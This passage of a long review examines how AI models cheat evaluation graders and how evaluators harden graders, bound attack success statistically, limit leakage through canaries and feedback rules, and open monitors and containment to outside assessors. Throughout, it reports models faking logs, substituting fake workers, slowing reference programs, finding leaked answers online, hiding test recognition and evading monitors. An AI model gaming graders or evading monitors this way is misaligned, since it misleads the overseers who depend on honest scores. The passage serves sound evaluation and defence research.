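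Luna's access to the grader's code also mattered a great deal. When the researchers hid the code from Luna, Opus 5, which could read it, still succeeded in 91.2% of attempts after the final round. An organiser who hides a grader's code from invited attackers can expect similarly shallow repairs.

Repeated attacks help because a model can often get a false pass on the same task in several ways. In one SETA task, the model has to repair a program that shuts down its worker processes in an orderly way. Luna first faked the log entries that the grader read. After the grader was changed to check the processes directly, Luna altered a worker, then substituted fake workers, then made the fakes more convincing. After the fourth repair to the grader, Luna failed three times in a row. Opus 5 also failed three times in a row, even with the code, although it had succeeded on every attempt before the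 repairs.

When the researchers instead collected up to 15 attacks in advance and made one checked repair, Opus 5, given the code, succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Some of this difference may be due to less effort, since the single repair cost about a sixth as much as the full loop, which cost only $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

Dropping the checks on honest work made the graders look safer, because Opus 5's attack success rate with the code fell to 57.5%. But honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time, so an evaluator that judged its repairs by attacks alone would have chosen the worse grader.

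A more basic problem is that the method needs a solver to confirm that honest work still passes, which makes it difficult to use on hard tasks. All 102 tasks were therefore ones Luna could solve. Zhong and colleagues likewise started with 100 Terminal-Bench tasks and dropped those their solver could not do. But the tasks that best measure a stronger model are often the ones that weaker models fail. An evaluator could use expert-written solutions instead, but would need several for each task to avoid the mistake made on KernelBench.

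### Flaws that patches cannot reach

Wang and colleagues' BenchJack attacks passed nearly every task on nine of ten benchmarks. The researchers then had a coding agent repair the flaws BenchJack had found, and the repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks. But when they ran BenchJack afresh on the repaired benchmarks, only four of the repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half.

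The researchers continued with those four benchmarks and got the share below 10% on each within three rounds. WebArena and OSWorld reached zero. The paper says the share started near 100%, but AgentBench started at 33%. Choosing the benchmarks where the first repair had worked also makes the loop look more effective than it would be on a typical benchmark. The published results give only attack rates, so they don't show whether any of these graders now reject honest work, as the KernelBench grader did.

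Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench to design. The agent can tamper with the environment in which the grader runs, including any new check added there. Experiments by Zeng and colleagues support this explanation. Moving Terminal-Bench's graders to a separate sandbox cut the success rate of published attacks by Opus 5 from 95.4% to 18.3% before any repairs. When the researchers ran the whole attack-and-repair loop without moving the graders, 82.0% of those attacks still worked at the end.

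Some tasks leave a grader nothing to check. Zhong and colleagues mention one that asks the model to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the sandbox, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. The evaluator would have to rebuild the test so that the grader can inspect the underlying disk, or drop the task.

In other cases a full repair would remove part of what the test is meant to measure. Staff at the AI developer Poolside became suspicious when a model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model had been finding the answers in the history of the project files. After staff removed that history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, and when staff blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries.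 Cutting off the web altogether would have stopped this, but many tasks require downloads, and looking things up is part of a programmer's job.

An evaluator can instead examine how each run passed. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, from April 2026, requires a transcript for every passing run on the public leaderboard. An AI judge reads the transcript, and a run that used a loophole scores zero. Such judges make mistakes too. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score transcripts for signs of cheating. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of attacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. Adams and colleagues add that a judge designed around known kinds of cheating will miss new ones.

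### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A repaired grader usually does well against the attacks that led to the repairs, but researchers who study attacks on AI models have learned to distrust this kind of evidence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against people who try to get harmful output from a model or to hijack it with hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones.

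Nasr's team studied how each defence worked, designed attacks to suit it and put substantial resources into improving those attacks. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. One defence that had let through only 2% of a standard set of attacks let through 96% of the new ones. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human attackers collectively succeeded in every case.

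These were defences for models. A grader differs in some ways, such as that a model taking a test once has little chance to study the grader or learn from failure. Zhong and colleagues relied on this when they produced their KernelBench attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader. They reasoned that the attacker would have submitted the same work each time, because it could see neither the grader's code nor its own results.

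The argument is reasonable when a model takes a test once, but it fails for training, where the model makes thousands of attempts and learns from the score for each. Nasr and colleagues used this process, reinforcement learning, as one of their attack methods. Training therefore exposes a grader to an adaptive attack even if nobody intends it.

Zeng and colleagues' results show how much a grader's apparent strength can depend on the choice of attack. Opus 5's attacks on the hardened Terminal-Bench graders succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when it had descriptions of published attacks, 12.1% when it had to find its own, and 63.1% when it could read the grader. An evaluator who tested only the published attacks would have concluded that the graders were nearly secure.

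### What a failed attack proves

Failed attacks only put an upper limit on how often similar attacks are likely to succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This probability is below 5% when *p* is greater than 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, so that value is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. It is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

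| Failed attempts, with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 (enough for the loops to label a task robust) | 63% |
| 49 (new attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro on the KernelBench task) | 5.9% |
| 133 (published attacks on the same task) | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The label "robust" is therefore based on very little evidence. The loop gave it to one KernelBench task after three failed attacks, but Opus 5 then beat the grader by doing the calculation on a part of the machine that the timer did not measure. Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks without the code, and Zeng and colleagues report that 201 of them withstood three further attempts after hardening. An attack that works one time in three has about a 30% chance of failing three times in a row, so some of the 201 are probably still exploitable.

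The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. The 133 published attacks were about nine attempts at each of 15 strategies. If attempts at the same strategy tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 15 attempts than to 133, and 15 failed attempts give a bound of 18%. Spreading attempts over many tasks also weakens the bound for each task. Three failed attempts on each of 100 tasks suggest an average success rate below about 1%, but the bound for any single task is still 63%.

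Even a 1% bound on an attack's success rate may be too high. Over 10,000 attempts in training, an attack that works 1% of the time would produce about 100 false passes for the model to learn from.

The bound applies only to attacks by the same attacker with the same information, instructions and budget. The success rate *p* depends on all of these as well as on the grader, so earlier failures don't limit *p* when any of these change. On the 53 KernelBench tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, Opus 5 failed in all 159 attempts without the grader's code, which gives a bound of 1.9%. With the code, the same model succeeded against the same graders in 81.1% of attempts.

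A stronger model can fall outside the bound even without extra information, because it may think of attacks that the weaker one never would. Zhong and colleagues describe an attack that made a program look fast by slowing down the reference program. None of 49 attackers without the code found it, but two with the code did. The researchers point out that the attack didn't strictly require the code, so a cleverer attacker might have worked it out from how the test calculates speed.

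An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption in another way. It learns from each failure, so its attempts are not repeated draws from one distribution, and its hundredth may have a much better chance than its first. Once it finds a route that works, it can reuse that route, and *p* jumps from nearly zero to nearly one.

Failed attacks are most informative when the attacker closely resembles the model that will take the test. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation tend to think of the same attacks, so a grader that has withstood one of them should be fairly safe from another. This protection ends when the next generation arrives, and an evaluator would then need to attack the grader again with the new model, giving it at least as much information and as many attempts as it could have during testing or training.

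## What can such an exercise leak?

An evaluator that attacks its graders again for each new model builds up a collection of successful attacks, transcripts and repaired code. This collection would help anyone who wants to inflate their model's score. It can leak through a published report, an indiscreet attacker, or the scores that attackers see while they work.

After attacking the spreadsheet test, a participant might know the correct tax on each invoice. She might also know that the grader compares columns D and H, or that the monitor accepts any edit the model calls a formatting fix. Someone who reads only a news story about the exercise still learns that models can cheat on such tests. These kinds of knowledge are useful to different people, and the evidence of harm is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

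| What leaks | Use to a developer seeking a better score | Use to a malicious user | Use to a model that reads it | Basis for the concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Can train a model on them | Little, unless the tasks describe dangerous work | Can recall answers or recognise the test | Measured in released models |
| How the grader decides | Can tune a model to the grader's gaps | Can get bad work accepted where the same grader checks real work | Can aim at the check instead of the task | Measured in experiments |
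| What a monitor misses | Can get a run past a leaderboard's checks for cheating | Can hide misuse | Can hide misbehaviour | Mostly judgement |
| That graders can be cheated | Almost none | Little | May become more inclined to cheat | One preliminary experiment with a great deal of text |

### Answers

In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a better detector had flagged 11 problems that the model, working as several agents, had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. The model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved five of its 11 flagged problems on the rerun.

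Across the two models, 13 of the 22 flagged solutions still succeeded without the leak. Counting all 22 as failures would have understated what the models could do, the same difficulty METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. The leak distorted the scores slightly, but the correction covers only the problems that the detector caught, and Anthropic's earlier detector had missed them.

Models can also learn test answers in training. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it tried to prevent this by removing training documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. It also removed documents that shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with a test (a token is a word or part of a word), and documents that carried a special marker.

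Some test material got through anyway. Anthropic found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers from AIME, an American mathematics competition, still in the training data. One AIME problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working led to 27903/32768, which would give 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorised.

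The documents that the filters missed resemble those an invited attack produces. A report on the exercise paraphrases the tasks and quotes models' attempts at them, so filters that look for exact copies will miss much of it.

### Canary strings

The special marker is a *canary string*, a unique run of characters that a test's author puts in its files so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own canary strings, so that developers who had never heard of those benchmarks would still filter them out.

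The strings have worked poorly. According to the same post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could all reproduce the BIG-bench canary, so each had probably trained on documents that contained it. The Opus 4.5 result is puzzling because Anthropic says it filtered documents containing that string out of the training data.

Google, by contrast, looks for the text of benchmark questions and does not filter on canaries. According to the post, this misses benchmarks nobody thought to list, transcripts of models working through test problems, and online expert debates about answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method should catch the transcripts and discussions even without a canary. The commenter would still have preferred to use both methods, which seems right because they miss different documents.

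A model could learn a canary string without seeing any test items, because bloggers who write about evaluations also put the string in their posts. This weakens the argument in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, which infers from a reproduced canary that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

Even if every honest developer respected canaries, they would prevent only accidental contamination. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary does nothing against a developer who wants the test in the training data. They are still worth using. Anthropic recommends attaching canaries to models' responses as well as to the tests themselves, and the organiser of an invited attack could easily add them to its transcripts and reports. A canary stops protecting the material as soon as somebody paraphrases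 it without copying the string.

### Recognising the test

A model can benefit from knowing about a test even without the answers. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, or hide an ability it would use elsewhere. Anthropic's changelog links its BrowseComp corrections to a separate post on this *evaluation awareness*.

Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. According to the model's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Opus 4.6 scored better on this measure than Opus 4.5, but other analysis suggested that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. Thezvi predicts that the count will rise and then fall as models improve, because a sufficiently capable model will notice the test and not mention it. A falling count is therefore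 not reassuring by itself.

According to the post on its contamination, Gemini 3 often mistakes other situations for evaluations. This may be less harmful to an evaluator than accurate recognition, because a model can behave differently during tests only if it can distinguish them from other situations.

Publishing a test's details plausibly makes the test easier for a model to recognise. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's public paper and code and used them to reason about the grader. The canary could also give a test away if the model sees it in a task file. Replacing the questions wouldn't help much. Even if the spreadsheet test used new invoices in every run, a model that had read about it would still recognise a workbook with 40 invoices and an empty column D.

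### What each score gives away

A test can leak even if nobody publishes anything about it, because every score carries some information about the hidden items. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model based on its score will gradually fit it to those particular items. Statisticians have worked out how severe this overfitting can become.

Suppose that a test has *n* items, which its author picked at random from a much larger pool. A model's true accuracy is the share of the whole pool that it would get right, and its score on the test is an estimate of that share. If a developer fixes *k* models in advance, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

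2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*).

With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, this probability is 5% when ε is 0.023, so all 1,000 scores are very likely to be within about 2 points of the truth.

The formula no longer holds if the developer looks at each score before choosing the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* by counting the possible feedback. If the feedback so far takes *b* bits to write down, there are 2<sup>*b*</sup> possibilities, and each might have led the developer to a different next model. A guarantee has to cover all of these models, so the bound on the probability of a misleading score grows by a factor of 2<sup>*b*</sup>. A single score on a 10,000-item test takes about 13 bits, which allows for about 10,000 different next models.

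Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to reveal less. The developer asks whether a result from the training data also holds on the hidden data. If it does, the developer learns only that; otherwise, the developer gets a number with random noise added. The number of questions the developer can safely ask then grows exponentially with *n*, as long as no more than about *n*² of the results fail to hold.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a fixed margin η, and rounds it to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the published figure can change only about 1/η times, however many models people submit. Blum and Hardt prove that the chance of the published best score being wrong by more than ε + η is at most

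exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) × log(4*k*/η) + 1).

A larger margin reduces leakage but makes the published score coarser. With the best margin, the error is of the order (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, although the full theorem has a slightly larger logarithm. The table compares the rules for 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions. "Before constants" means that the theory gives the growth rate but not the fixed multiplier.

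| Rule | Size of error | With *n* = 10,000 and *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions fixed in advance | √(log(40*k*)/2*n*), at 95% confidence | 2.3 points |
| Each submission depends on earlier scores, all reported in full | Order √(*k*/*n*) | 32 points before constants |
| Each submission depends on earlier feedback, under the Ladder | Order (log *k*/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup> | 9 points before constants, 16 at 95% confidence with them |

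A determined participant can do roughly 32 points of damage to an ordinary leaderboard, whereas 16 points is the largest error likely under the Ladder, and the real error may be much smaller. Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can guarantee an error below the order √(log *k*/*n*), which is 2.6 points here before constants. The Ladder prevents a good part of the loss, but perhaps not all of it.

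### Does this happen in practice?

These are worst cases, and ordinary competitions are far less severe. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. They compared the public rankings with final rankings based on test data that the organisers had used only once. Allouah and Duchi (2026) summarise the result in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* as little evidence of severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt had suggested that this could be because participants who respond only when a model clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

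AI agents seem to behave similarly, at least when nobody encourages them to do otherwise. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets. Some agents saw full scores, while others learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far. The agents with one-bit feedback did as well or better. In another test, a fresh agent could largely reproduce the best models from a 32-token description, which has little room for quirks of the test data.

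One-bit feedback also has a tighter guarantee, because the formula counts only the possible positions of the improvements among the attempts. If no more than ten of 1,000 submissions improve on the best, each new best score on a 10,000-item test is within about 5 points of its true value at 95% confidence.

The agents' good behaviour depended on their access and instructions. When Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. An invited attacker has the same kind of instructions, so the worst-case bounds are a better guide for an attack exercise than experience from ordinary competitions.

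*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. If the test size is fixed, the error therefore grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts produce twice the error of one. Attackers who share notes could have much the same effect.

Reporting scores on several criteria is another problem. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed for reliable best scores grows only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria exceeds a constant times log *k*, the test size needed grows with √*k*. They do not give the constant, but log *k* is only about 7 when *k* is 1,000, and a safety evaluation may well report more than seven scores. Even revealing only whether a new version was accepted or rejected leaks some information.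 *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) criticises earlier methods for self-improving agents because they ignore this leak, and sets aside part of the permitted error for every possible history of decisions.

The statistical problem is worse for most agent tests because they are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks. With 1,000 submissions fixed in advance, the bound is already 24 points, and the Ladder's error is about 43 points, ignoring constant factors. None of this mathematics covers forged scores, because it assumes that the grader marks each item correctly.

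Organisers should therefore have attackers work on spare tasks rather than the ones that count. Someone looking for flaws in the spreadsheet test's grader needs the real grading program but not the real invoices. The mistake with column H would be just as visible with invented invoices, and attackers would then learn nothing about the real test from their scores.

### Does secrecy about the grader help?

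Spare tasks keep the answers secret, but attackers still need to see the grader. Some people argue that there is little to protect, because capable models probe graders even when the details are unpublished, and a secret flaw does not get fixed. Some experimental evidence supports both points, but the argument does not apply equally to all graders.

When Zeng and colleagues attacked Terminal-Bench before any repairs, hiding the code stopped fewer than a third of the attacks that worked for Claude Opus 5 when it could read the code. After the repairs, hiding the code stopped about four fifths of them. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern.

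Hiding a grader's code therefore helps its owner little until the grader has been tested and repaired, after which it helps a good deal. This makes sense if repairs first remove the flaws an attacker can guess, leaving mostly those that can be found only by reading the code.

The experiments also showed that repairs by a model that could not read the grader gave little protection against an attacker that could. This suggests that the owner should hide everything from the tested models but not from invited attackers and repairers. The owner then has the advantage that Anderson describes for secret software.

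That arrangement has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a score from a grader they can't see, and the secrecy fails if any participant leaks the details or any agent that can reach the evaluator's servers finds them. Secrecy may also have done harm in the Hugging Face incident, since the agents went looking for information about a check that didn't exist. Whether the protection outweighs these drawbacks is a judgement that probably differs between a public leaderboard, where people need to check the result, and a private test of dangerous abilities.

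### What a monitor misses

A list of behaviours that a monitor fails to flag is probably the most dangerous thing an exercise can produce. A false pass on a coding benchmark misleads customers, but an attacker who knows a monitor's gaps can use them to avoid detection. Companies use monitors to catch people who misuse a model and agents that misbehave during real work.

There is little evidence that publishing a list of a monitor's gaps would make evasion easier. The claim rests on judgement and on the analogy with graders. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting the attention of automated monitors. That experimental finding concerns the model's ability, and Anthropic does not attribute it to anything the model had read.

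How long a gap stays dangerous depends on its cause. If a monitor misses one trick, its owner can privately update it with examples within days. If the monitor misses behaviour because it has access only to an agent's actions and not its reasoning, the gap may last as long as the design. An organiser could immediately publish the share of attacks that a monitor missed and withhold the examples until someone has closed the gap. This requires agreeing on a redaction rule before the exercise begins.

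### Can writing about cheating teach models to cheat?

The most general worry is that models learn to cheat from reading that models cheat. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in January 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of fictional documents, one describing a Claude that often reward hacks and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained an example of a hack. Both mentioned reward hacking about equally often, so the comparison tests the effect of what the documents claimed about Claude rather than the effect of the topic.

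The researchers further trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with tempting shortcuts. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5% after the documents about an honest one. In a Haiku model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. But one model did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second.

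More serious behaviour remained rare. When the model could overwrite the function that graded its code, it tried to in 0.09% of cases after reading about Claude cheating, compared with 0.02% for the baseline. Realistic safety training then reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero, leaving only slight increases in milder forms of reward hacking.

In an additional experiment, the researchers took models that showed very little interest in reward after their later training and put them in a simple environment that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more, but those earlier trained on documents about a cheating Claude also reasoned about reward much more often. The documents may have left a tendency that ordinary tests did not detect.

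The models were trained on far more text than any single publication could supply. The set about a cheating Claude contained 150 million tokens, and the models were trained on it three times. Most of the effect came within the first 59 million tokens, roughly equal to 4,000 long research papers, with no other text mixed in. One report on an invited attack would be a negligible addition to a normal training set. The combined literature and news coverage about cheating models might not be negligible, but this experiment, which Hu and colleagues call preliminary, doesn't show whether it would be.

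What a model has read about cheating may also affect how it interprets its own cheating. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a copy of the Anthropic paper on models that learned to cheat in real coding tasks, offers the hypothesis that ordinary training text had taught the models to associate reward hacking with bad intentions, so learning to hack also led them to misbehave in other ways. If that is right, how people write about cheating matters as well as how much they write.

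A forum post on the January 2025 study, *consider keeping your threat models private*, recommends limiting public discussion of AI threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or potentially catastrophic, and sharing the rest. The advice rests on judgement, but it fits the evidence fairly well. Most of the flaws in public benchmarks are old security mistakes, such as trusting a file that an adversary can edit, and describing them in general terms adds little to what is already in a model's training data.

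### Should audit tools be public?

A tool that automatically finds flaws spreads knowledge in a more usable form than a report does. Wang and colleagues published BenchJack's source code and prompts, along with a condensed version that a commercial coding agent can load with one command. Their paper also includes working attacks on the benchmarks they audited.

The BenchJack paper argues that manual review cannot keep up, because new benchmarks appear every month, each with its own harness, sandbox and scoring program. Searching transcripts for cheating afterwards costs money on every run, works only once a model has cheated, and misses many cases. A free tool lets a benchmark's author find the flaws before anybody relies on the scores. The experiments show that BenchJack can find serious flaws, but the claim that publishing it does more good than harm is a judgement.

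A dishonest developer can use the same command to run the tool on a benchmark before its maintainers do. Attackers also have less work to do, because they can stop at the first flaw that gives them the score they want, while maintainers have to find and repair every flaw. A tested agent with web access might even find a published attack during the test and use it.

The strength of these objections depends on what the tool adds. BenchJack is largely a set of instructions for a coding agent that anyone can rent, and Zeng and colleagues' models found many false passes without such a tool. An academic with a new benchmark and no security training gains far more from BenchJack than a developer skilled enough to train a competitive model, who hardly needs it.

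Restricting such tools could also hinder people who repair benchmarks. A maintainer who audits a benchmark with a commercial model may already trigger its safeguards, as Houlamy and colleagues did. A dishonest developer could instead use an internal model without safeguards.

The stronger objection is to publishing finished attacks along with the tool. A cheater can use a finished attack on a named benchmark immediately, and maintainers don't need it published because they can learn from a general description of the flaw and run the tool privately to see the details. Researchers could release the tool right away and hold back each working attack until the maintainers have had time to respond, as they would with a flaw in ordinary software. Tools that only read a benchmark, like the one Tu and colleagues used, raise less concern because a cheater would still have to write the attack.

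## What have labs and evaluators opened to attack, and on what terms?

A researcher who withholds a working attack until the system's owner has fixed the flaw needs an agreement with the owner on who may attack which systems, how long a repair may take, and who decides what to make public. AI developers have set such terms many times for their models and products, but less often for the graders, harnesses and monitors that test those models. External researchers with inside access to these systems usually work under contracts that give the developer a say in what they publish.

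### Public exercises and bounties

Public benchmarks are the easiest evaluations to attack, because anyone can download one and work on a private copy. The Berkeley team audited ten of them without needing permission, but nobody had promised to read the results or fix anything.

One public exercise with such a promise took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants earned cash for showing that the institute needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and decided what to change in the documentation. Participants were in effect attacking the developer's claims about its model, which is closer to attacking an evaluation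 than most contests come. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, also asked the public to report faulty questions after its release in 2025. Such requests can uncover the false fails that attackers tend to overlook.

Most contests target the models. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are sponsoring Gray Swan's latest contest, its largest so far, according to Kahn. Participants hide instructions in a web page or forum post and try to get an agent to follow them while it works on something else. Gray Swan also wants its test environments attacked, to see whether an agent could escape from them, but leaves these attacks to its own staff and outside parties. It also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. For these private contests, it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

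An open invitation also depends on having people who can accept it. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The most successful participant in the original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. The community grew to about 15,000 people and has not shrunk, but Fredrikson says keeping it together took a lot of work. An open call for flaws in graders would probably attract even fewer people, unless participants used AI agents for much of the searching.

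OpenAI's bug bounty pays well but seems to have a different purpose. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. A report earns more if it includes a reliable demonstration, which helps engineers isolate and fix the bug. OpenAI also topped up rewards from the previous 30 days that would have been higher under the new rates.

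Pogorelec describes a programme for security flaws in OpenAI's software and mentions no graders, harnesses or monitors. A flaw that let an intruder into the servers that run evaluations might still qualify. But a grader that gives full marks for an empty answer exposes no customer data and gives nobody control of a machine, so a severity scale designed for software would probably rate the flaw low, even if a decision to release a model depended on the grader's scores.

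Other bounties have similar limits. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a 34-author paper, Longpre and Appel observe that developers who include AI systems in their bounties often accept only reports of security flaws. They recommend that developers also accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws. Broken graders could count as such flaws, though the proposal doesn't mention them specifically.

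Longpre and Appel also propose a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they want figures on how often the problem appears. A report on a grader would need further details, such as which model attacked the grader, how many attempts that model made and whether it could read the grader's code.

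### Assessors under contract

OpenAI uses the term *third-party assessors* for the organisations that test its models under contract. Longpre and Appel reserve "third party" for researchers who have no contract with the developer, so they would call these organisations second parties. Whichever term is used, the contract determines what the assessors see and what they may publish.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: some assessors run their own tests of a model, subject experts try it on realistic tasks, and others review OpenAI's methods. Reviewing methods comes closest to an invited attack on an evaluation. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI then asked outsiders to find weaknesses in the procedure and, over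 several weeks, gave them records of the tests and details of the training.

OpenAI changed the procedure in response to the reviewers' recommendations, and published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Other developers would do well to copy this, because it lets readers judge the rejected criticism. Still, the reviewers gave advice on the method and did not try to make it produce a wrong result.

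In September 2026 OpenAI published a longer list of what it wants assessors to examine. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas of work and seven principles for carrying it out. The first area is the *safety case*, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions, and whether training rewards deception or reward hacking. The second area is safeguards, which assessors would attack with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how the safeguards work. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls, sandboxing and detection under realistic conditions.

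This puts sandboxes and monitors within the scope of authorised attacks, at least in principle. Graders are included less directly. An assessor who doubts the evidence in a safety case could ask how OpenAI calculated a score, which could easily lead to testing whether the grader can be fooled.

The first agreements under this approach followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Embedded assessors work inside OpenAI and use some of its internal resources. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the plans. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers and that monitors could detect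 the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it seems a lot like a contractor.

Transluce has the assignment closest to an audit of graders. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can see selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can also read the raw reasoning of a few models and try some of their own tools and tests on them.

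The old transcripts could be the most valuable part, because they could show how many earlier results were wrong. Transluce can ask for further access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish its requests, any refusals and how these affected its conclusions, so readers will know where the review is weakest.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

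An employee who sees an odd score while checking an evaluation can look through the code and ask colleagues to find the cause, but an assessor with a fixed list of documents would have to request the relevant file without knowing it exists. Even an employee can miss something important, as the leaders of OpenAI's response did with the agents' message board.

### Monitors and containment

Developers have allowed a few outside organisations to attack their monitors. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities in a pilot exercise, which METR described in October. According to Mowshowitz, METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to run another exercise. Apollo attacked the monitor on Anthropic's coding agent in a separate pilot. AISI tested two developers' monitors, found weaknesses and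 reported them so they could be fixed.

METR's result is good evidence that outsiders can find gaps a developer's staff have missed. But we can learn little from it about how well the monitor works overall, because a monitor with "several vulnerabilities" could miss one attack in a hundred or one in two. The share of attacks that got past the monitor would be more informative.

OpenAI tests its containment mostly by having its own models attack it continually, as part of the defences the company set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Training now runs without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

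OpenAI has a central stop system for other emergencies. *Control Room* says that the system covers every job in the company's research infrastructure that generates model output, including evaluations, and halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, model output stops too. This is the safer way to fail, since an agent that disabled the system would also halt itself.

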